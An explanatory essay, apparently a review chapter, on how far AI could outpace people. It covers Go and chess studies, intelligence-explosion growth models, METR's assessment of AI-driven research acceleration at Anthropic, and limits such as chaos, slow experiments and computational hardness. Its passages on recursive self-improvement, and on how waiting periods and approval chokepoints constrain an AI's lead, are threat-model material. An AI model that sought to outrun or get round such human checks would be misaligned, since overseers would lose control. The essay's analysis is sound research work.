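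Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, proposed a way to measure this progress, which they call the Human-AI Gap. For each move in a game between people, a superhuman program chooses the move it would have played. It then estimates the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves:

gap = chance after the program's move − chance after the person's move

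If the chances are 55% and 52%, the gap for that move is 3 percentage points. Over 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020, the average gap was 3.5 points. The median was only 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss.

For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study the program's moves but not the calculations behind them, and this seems to have helped them little. They improved, and the gap shrank, after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero showed them the estimated value of any move and the continuation the program predicted.

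Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked much further back, at 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play, as judged by KataGo, changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, moves that started a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, but afterwards they scored only 0.09 lower.

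Professionals may have improved partly by memorising the programs' moves, but memory can't easily explain all of the gain. When the researchers set aside the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found a similar improvement in the rest. The improvement also appeared in replies to opponents' moves that the program would not have chosen, and well beyond move 20, by which point almost every game is new.

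These studies cannot show whether the gap between people and the best programs narrowed, because they compare people with a fixed standard. People clearly came closer to the version of KataGo used to evaluate them, but the programs improved too. AlphaGo Master was rated more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, and KataGo is still getting stronger ten years after that match. Nobody has converted the professionals' gain into rating points, but it would have to be very large to match the programs' gain. Learning from AI most likely made the gap grow more slowly but did not shrink it.

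The fastest learning may be over. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026, meaning how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. High tension makes a position hard to handle because one move can affect several fights at once. Tension in human games began to rise around 2008, peaked near the level of strong programs in 2016–2019, and then fell somewhat but stayed above its old level. Tension measures style rather than strength, and beginners' games have the most of it because their fights are so disorderly. But the study also found that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the programs' error rate appears to stay low. People have learned to enter complicated positions like those the programs play, but they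 still handle them less well.

### Human–machine teams in chess

If people and programs make different mistakes, a team of both might beat either alone. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov tried this in a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers had removed much of his advantage of calculating further and more accurately than his opponent.

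The teams' most famous success came in 2005, in an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, both rated below 1700, won using three ordinary computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their strength was comparing the programs' suggestions and knowing which positions each program handled badly.

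That skill lost value as the programs improved. A human partner helps only by overruling the program when it is wrong, and stronger programs made far fewer mistakes. People remained as likely as ever to see mistakes that weren't there, and overruling the program in those cases did harm. During the 2010s, human partners came to contribute very little at normal playing speeds.

Software can also do part of the manager's job. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play in different styles, then used a simple rule to choose among them based on their search results. The team was 50 Elo points stronger than a single AlphaZero. The gain came from combining different assessments, as it had for Cramton and Stephen, but with no person involved.

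It is still unclear whether people add anything to programs in correspondence chess. Players have days for each move and may use any program they like, which gives them the best possible chance to contribute. Most games between strong players now end in draws. The people may be contributing nothing, which would make the games contests between near-identical programs. But if perfect play leads to a draw, the teams of people and programs may also be playing so well that even a real human contribution no longer changes the result. More games of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would match unaided programs against the teams with equal time and hardware, starting from unbalanced openings like those Pohl uses, so that the stronger side had a realistic chance to win.

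## Models of an advantage that feeds on itself

Go professionals had to learn from KataGo one person at a time, but once an AI system learns something, anyone with enough computers can copy it thousands of times. This difference matters more as computing power grows, and it may matter most in AI research, where better AI helps make even better AI.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over people and that more computing power increases:

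| Advantage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing speed | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds |
| Thinking speed | An AI can take each step faster or follow more lines of thought at once |
| Memory | An AI can hold far more in mind than a person and memorise large parts of the internet |
| Moving between machines | An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer |
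| Exact copying | A copy has the original's memories as well as its code, and people can pause it, restart it or back it up |
| Shared experience | Copies can pass on what they learn directly, without putting it into words |

People benefit from faster computers too, because they can analyse more data, but AI benefits more. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect these advantages to widen the capability gap.

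Their estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year combines three trends. Each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get three times as much out of the same hardware. These multiply to about 11, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of such growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For each copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

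Spending can't grow at that rate indefinitely. But even without that growth, they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

However, more copies don't automatically mean more ability. A thousand copies of KataGo would all have had the same blind spot. Being slow may also be an advantage. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. An AI without that limit might never need such models, and so might not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to provide some of them, but nobody knows whether it provides enough.

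### The growth equation

All these advantages would increase even if people did all the research, but a feedback loop would add to them. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Self-play is a limited version of this loop, because a better player produces better training games but doesn't redesign itself.

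Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that recent models of the loop most often use:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much today's capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. The speed less than doubles if r is between 0 and 1, and more than doubles if r is above 1.

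The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Years | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 10.6 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | Infinite |

When r is 1, A grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 years. When r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.65 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into five years, which mathematicians call a singularity.

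The values in the three columns are still close after one year. Someone measuring AI progress then would struggle to tell 2.7 from 3.1, though the first path leads to 148 and the second to infinity.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent depends on two things that economists have studied in ordinary research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

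dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort.

If the number of researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

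AI can supply researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research labour it provides per unit of computing power. With C units of computing power, the workforce L is C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation and holding C fixed gives

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Growth is then about 15% faster than before the doubling. If β were 1.2 instead, r would be 0.5 and every doubling would take longer than the last.

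Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in efficiency or labour, because A measures how much work AI can do, not how intelligent it is. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make AI good at everything, because performance may level off where a computer can't check the answers. The loop could then run very fast in AI research and mathematics without giving AI a similar lead in diplomacy.

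### Why the generation time matters

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential runs to infinity. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of A. More generally, if the speed of progress is some function f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

taken from the starting level upwards. The integral adds up the time A spends at each level on the way. A reaches infinity on a definite date only if that total is finite.

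For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite. This function might describe a group of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the group grows. Growth is still faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite. If A starts at 2, it reaches a 45-digit number after five years.

Few functions behave this way, but the case matters because AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. People or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help make the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

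Suppose r is 2 and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after five years. However large the gains are, A is still finite after any number of years, because there have been only finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount.

A can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

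The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first hundred take about five years and the first million about 14, but the total grows without limit. Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up to infinity

The second condition is weak, because the gains can shrink from round to round as long as their sum has no limit. A singularity therefore depends mainly on how quickly the rounds shorten and hardly at all on the size of each gain.

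Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI might take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out unless the slower ones continued.

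If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, until capability approaches a ceiling. For example, if every generation improves AI by 50%, cutting the generation time from a year to a month raises annual growth from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold.

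### Thorstad's objection and the replies

Even a long period of accelerating growth requires r to stay above 1 while A rises many times over. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and add that friction in finite systems usually slows growth long before it approaches infinity. In the example with r = 1.2, acceleration would stop if β rose from 0.5 to 0.7 as the easy ideas ran out. Any further rise would make progress slow down.

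One reply is that the equation only needs to hold for a while. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. With r = 1.2, A passes 1,000 after about three years and nine months. If progress stopped there, the prediction of infinity would be wrong, but AI would still be a thousand times as efficient as at the start.

Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that for most of the last million years, the human population grew faster the larger it became. Accelerating growth can therefore last through an enormous increase in population, but it can also end, as it did in the twentieth century, when population growth began to slow.

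Ord also replies that rapid change doesn't require acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against a singularity but much weaker against a very large lead. The size of the lead depends on where friction sets in, which Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

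Measurements can settle only part of the dispute. If AI capability (A) grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, though the rising growth rate might seem to be taking A to infinity. Ord therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times as well as their rate of progress.

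The choice of measure can also affect whether there is a singularity. Switching between a rating and the corresponding odds makes no difference, because either both become infinite or both stay finite. But some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Similarly, an infinite METR time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but the system could still lack other abilities.

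### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to measure the feedback loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

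The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.

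A speed-up is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

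Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

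The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

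METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation, though METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A single improvement in training would raise the rate of progress once, after which it would stay roughly constant, while a strong feedback loop should keep raising it. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

Most existing evidence on the automation of AI research comes from benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering and give little evidence of how well AI chooses research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of staff, and how the computing power is divided up. These figures would show more directly whether AI is replacing human research labour.

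### How much faster researchers must be working

If METR is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra explains that AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half, and the contribution from computing power doesn't change, better methods must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

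Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must then do four to nine times as much work to find better methods two to three times as fast. Because they also use up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much work. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

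That agreement is weak evidence, because people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra's calculation also shows how much of the extra labour a shortage of experiments would waste. The square root corresponds to λ = 0.5 in Jones's equation, so with computing power fixed, r would be above 1 only if β were below 0.5.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

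In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

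In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The claim is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

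### Forecasts of the step beyond human level

In 2022 Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked more than 700 machine-learning researchers what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. Most of these researchers expected that further advance to take many years, but they answered before AI did much AI research.

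The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects a much faster step. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter as of August 2026. The forecasters' preferred method started from how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted one from the speed-up, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and assumed that it would keep doubling. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5, until a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding.

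The group changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is five months ahead of "AI 2027", the group's earlier scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo expected it sooner than anyone else in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

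These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. That would be much less surprising, since Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But Mowshowitz thinks METR's higher figure should not have surprised forecasters so much, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

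The forecasts also assume that companies don't choose to slow down. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites Ars Technica. If the wait applied to every round of the feedback loop, each round would take at least 14 days, which would rule out a singularity. Capability could still grow almost twelvefold in a year if each of 26 rounds raised it by 10%.

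## Models of what limits an advantage

People could slow an AI's gains by requiring a wait between rounds of AI development. Other limits would apply whatever people chose. Luck decides some outcomes, experiments take time, some problems get harder much faster than computers improve, and the available data may not contain the answer. Each of these can limit what an AI gains from being more intelligent, but they differ greatly in how soon and how firmly they do so.

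### Chance and forecasting errors

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, meaning that nobody could give a better estimate from the information available. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast f and a true chance p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

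The p(1 − p) part is irreducible uncertainty, which even a perfect forecaster has to accept. The rest comes from the forecaster's own mistake.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 70% (perfect) | 0.21 |
| 60% or 80% | 0.22 |
| 50% (no idea) | 0.25 |

Being ten points off is a serious mistake, but it raises the expected error by only 0.01. Luck also hides the difference. It would take about 340 separate questions like this one for the perfect forecaster's expected lead to be twice the typical swing from luck. This arithmetic underlies Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI can't outperform people by much at geopolitical forecasting.

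A small difference in score can still be worth a lot. A weaker forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance, when the true chance is 70%, might sell a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if the event happens. A better forecaster who buys it makes an average profit of 10p, a return of 17%. As in poker, the advantage adds up if there are enough chances to use it.

The floor may also be lower than it looks. Suppose a forecaster notices a clue that divides these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but the lowest expected error falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Some of the error that seemed due to chance was due to ignorance, and it is hard to tell the two apart before someone finds the clue.

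### Chaos and the weather

Chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially, are the standard example of a limit on prediction. Weather is the best-known case. Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that forecasters have far fewer measurements than the atmosphere has ways to vary, and that any initial inaccuracy grows with time.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is about 1,000 times its original size. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. However good the theory is, forecasting 40 days ahead would take measurements 1,000 times as precise, and 60 days ahead would take a million times the precision.

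A 2016 draft of Sotala's paper quotes Neil Lawrence's more general version of the argument. Beyond some point, he writes, the future is "too misty to compute any more", and extra computing power doesn't help. Good decisions depend on predicting their results, so Lawrence concludes that anything's intelligence has a limit.

### Are people near the limits of prediction?

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that nothing shows people are close to them. Much of his evidence comes from research on human expertise. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if their field has stable clues to what will happen and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both and perform well, while intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether they were right, perform badly.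 Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting had practically no reliable clues. Nobody can say how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, though it would have been very different.

However, how predictable a field is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory. In a forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Computer models can include thousands of variables, but Klein found that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they can handle only about three causes and six steps, which he thought might reflect the limits of working memory.

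Sotala also argues that biology limits human intelligence for reasons unrelated to how useful more of it would be. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, and the brain uses a lot of energy. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these constraints allow. More intelligence seems to remain useful even at the top of the human range. In a long-running study of gifted young people, 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter and 19% of a group selected as the top 1 in 10,000. This evidence is weaker than it looks because very able students may also get better teaching and more opportunities.

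The argument from coincidence is stronger in some fields than in others. Nobody can pick lottery numbers better than chance, so people are already at the limit there, and no coincidence is needed to explain it. The argument is much more convincing where skilled people clearly do better than unskilled ones, because results there must depend partly on skill. Even then, it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, since people may be near the limit even if there is no evidence that they are.

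Sotala's better reply to Lawrence may be that winning doesn't require seeing far ahead. No AI could plan for every possibility, but chess experts can't work out a whole game in advance either, and they still beat novices by responding better to each new position. An AI that predicted the next week only slightly better than its rivals might build up a large lead if it could keep revising its plans.

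### Slow steps in a fast project

Suppose a research project takes five years, and experiments that nobody can hurry take up one of them. If s is the share of the time that can't be shortened, and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Here s is one fifth:

| Speed of everything except the experiments | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
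|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 years | 1 |
| 2 times | 3 years | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 1.04 years | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 1 year | 5 times |

Making the AI think 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves only about four months. Needing fewer experiments would help more. If better judgement halved the year of experiments, the maximum speed-up would rise from five times to ten times. Running experiments side by side would also help, unless each one depended on the result of the last.

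Some tests take far longer than a year. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI research has slow steps too, since even researchers made of software would have to wait for the results of larger and larger computing experiments. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn a job inside real organisations, though he says that success in transferring skills from games to more open-ended tasks would count against this.

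Slow steps don't stop the lead from growing, but they rule out a singularity if every round of improvement includes one.

### Problems that outgrow computers

If a plan consists of 10 yes-or-no choices that all affect one another, there are about 1,000 possible plans. With 20 choices there are about a million, and each further choice doubles the number. If the only method is to check every plan, a thousand times as much computing power allows for only ten more choices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a computer that could handle 60 choices this year could handle about 63 next year.

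Many real problems in scheduling and routing are "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most experts think none exists. Genewein and colleagues note that extra computing power alone is famously ineffective against such problems. But the difficulty usually concerns the worst cases and exact answers. A delivery company can use a route that is nearly the shortest, and good approximate methods often find one with little computation. More intelligence can therefore help by finding better approximate methods, even where more computing power barely helps.

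Nobody has proved that these problems are as hard as they seem. The exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, is roughly that the time needed to solve some of them must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it.

AI's lead over people can become overwhelming even where progress takes exponentially more computing power, as it did in chess, if the supply of computing power keeps growing exponentially. Research as a whole may follow a similar pattern. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If AI could do the same work and effective compute grew tenfold a year, 18 times as many AI researchers could run at the same cost after about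 15 months, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

### What the data do not contain

Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between at most 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. If a billion explanations were equally likely at the start, any reasoner, however intelligent, would need at least thirty such answers to be sure of finding the right one.

By the same calculation, the limit can appear to allow a large advantage. Luuk cites an estimate that there are about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules. If exactly one of them worked and all were equally likely, a perfect reasoner would need at least 110 yes-or-no tests to find it. Real tests seldom rule out half of the remaining candidates, so the practical number would be much higher. Even so, choosing tests well could keep it far below the roughly 10³³ tests needed to check every molecule individually.

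Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical learner that comes as close as possible to this kind of limit. It considers every explanation that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight and updates those weights as it observes the world. No other method predicts better from the same data, on an average over all those possible worlds that gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer could carry out its calculations. Even AIXI couldn't choose between two equally simple explanations that fitted all the data equally well.

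Luuk illustrates the limit with Archimedes, who may have been as brilliant as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity without later mathematics and measurements. Genewein and colleagues similarly think that a language model trained only on writing from before Newton, even an enormous amount of it, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. Both examples are plausible, but they combine a lack of measurements with a lack of earlier theoretical work. Luuk also mentions that Archimedes didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires no experiments. He lacked the centuries of other people's thinking that the proof built on, and a fast enough AI might do that thinking for itself.

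### A simulated race between searchers

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, combined several of these limits in a computer simulation. A searcher faces 100 hypotheses, some of which it already knows to be true. Most versions add 300 or 900 hypotheses that are certain to be useless. The searcher tests one hypothesis at a time, and it can test some only after confirming others. Luuk measured how long it takes to make every useful discovery it can reach.

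Intelligence is a single number, β, which is the chance that the searcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)r

Luuk gives a "regular" searcher a β of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one a β of 0.9. When 5% of the hypotheses are useful, the searchers' chances of success are 14.5% and 90.5%, so the superintelligent searcher succeeds about six times as often. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches nine.

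The table gives average times over 100 runs. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital versions and 100 in the physical ones. A "chokepoint" is a step that needs approval. It takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital version and 5 times as long in the physical one. Luuk placed ten chokepoints at the steps that lead to the most other steps.

| Version | Regular | Superintelligent | Speed-up |
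|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known, no added useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| 70% known, 300 useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, 10% known, 900 useless | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, 10% known, 900 useless | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Useless hypotheses made the superintelligent searcher's advantage much larger, almost entirely by slowing down the regular searcher. A search full of dead ends makes a difference in skill more obvious because poor judgement wastes so much time, whereas luck in forecasting makes the difference harder to see.

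The limits on the advantage, however, mostly follow from Luuk's assumptions. The ceiling of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers rather than measuring them in scientists or AI systems. The same superintelligent searcher was up to 55 times as fast as a "naive" searcher with a β of 0.009. A perfect searcher was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as the superintelligent one, which Luuk took as a sign that intelligence had almost stopped helping. But β can't exceed 1, so a searcher that starts at 0.9 has almost no room to improve.

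The model also fixes the time per test. Unsurprisingly, making each test take 100 times as long made the superintelligent searcher's whole task take about 93 times as long. Luuk calls the fixed time the model's strongest assumption and acknowledges that it leaves out better instruments, which could speed up all later tests. Each test also gives only a yes or a no, whereas a real experiment can provide evidence about many hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that richer results would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, but that factor can be large.

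For an open-ended domain, the simulation's most important assumption is that every searcher has the same discoveries to make. In each version, more intelligent searchers finished sooner, but all searchers confirmed roughly the same number of hypotheses and ended with about the same score. The simulation therefore can't show whether an AI would discover things that people never would.

Luuk writes that chokepoints slow superintelligent searchers disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital version, they added 41 units to the superintelligent searcher's time and 56 to the regular searcher's. The superintelligent searcher's time still rose by a larger percentage because it had been so short, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Approval steps can therefore greatly reduce an AI's relative advantage in speed while leaving it well ahead.

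Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. It shows clearly how delays and dead ends interact, but the size of the advantage in science has to be measured.

### Which limits could more intelligence relax?

Genewein and colleagues list six limits that would apply to any intelligence, however advanced. More intelligence could help with some of them:

| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do |
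|---|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing can send information faster than light | Get closer to the limit but not beyond it |
| Real time | An organism takes time to grow | Replace some experiments with simulations, if they are accurate enough |
| Moving matter | Building a factory takes time and energy | Find faster methods, but only for things that are physically possible |
| Missing information | Instruments have finite precision | Choose better measurements and design better instruments |
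| Computational hardness | NP-hard problems | Find good approximations and exploit special cases |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing in general, though it can settle many individual cases |

These limits are real, but they are little help in estimating how large the gap between AI and people could become. Genewein and colleagues admit that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. People face all six limits too, and in most fields nobody knows how far below them human performance is.

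Seven further obstacles might stop AI from getting far beyond people in the first place. Genewein and colleagues treat the strength of each one as an open question:

| Obstacle to AI progress | Could more capable AI help? |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Yes, by generating data through simulation and practice, or by learning from less |
| Money, chips and energy run short | Partly, by using them more efficiently and earning more |
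| Today's neural networks turn out to be inadequate | Yes, by helping to find a replacement |
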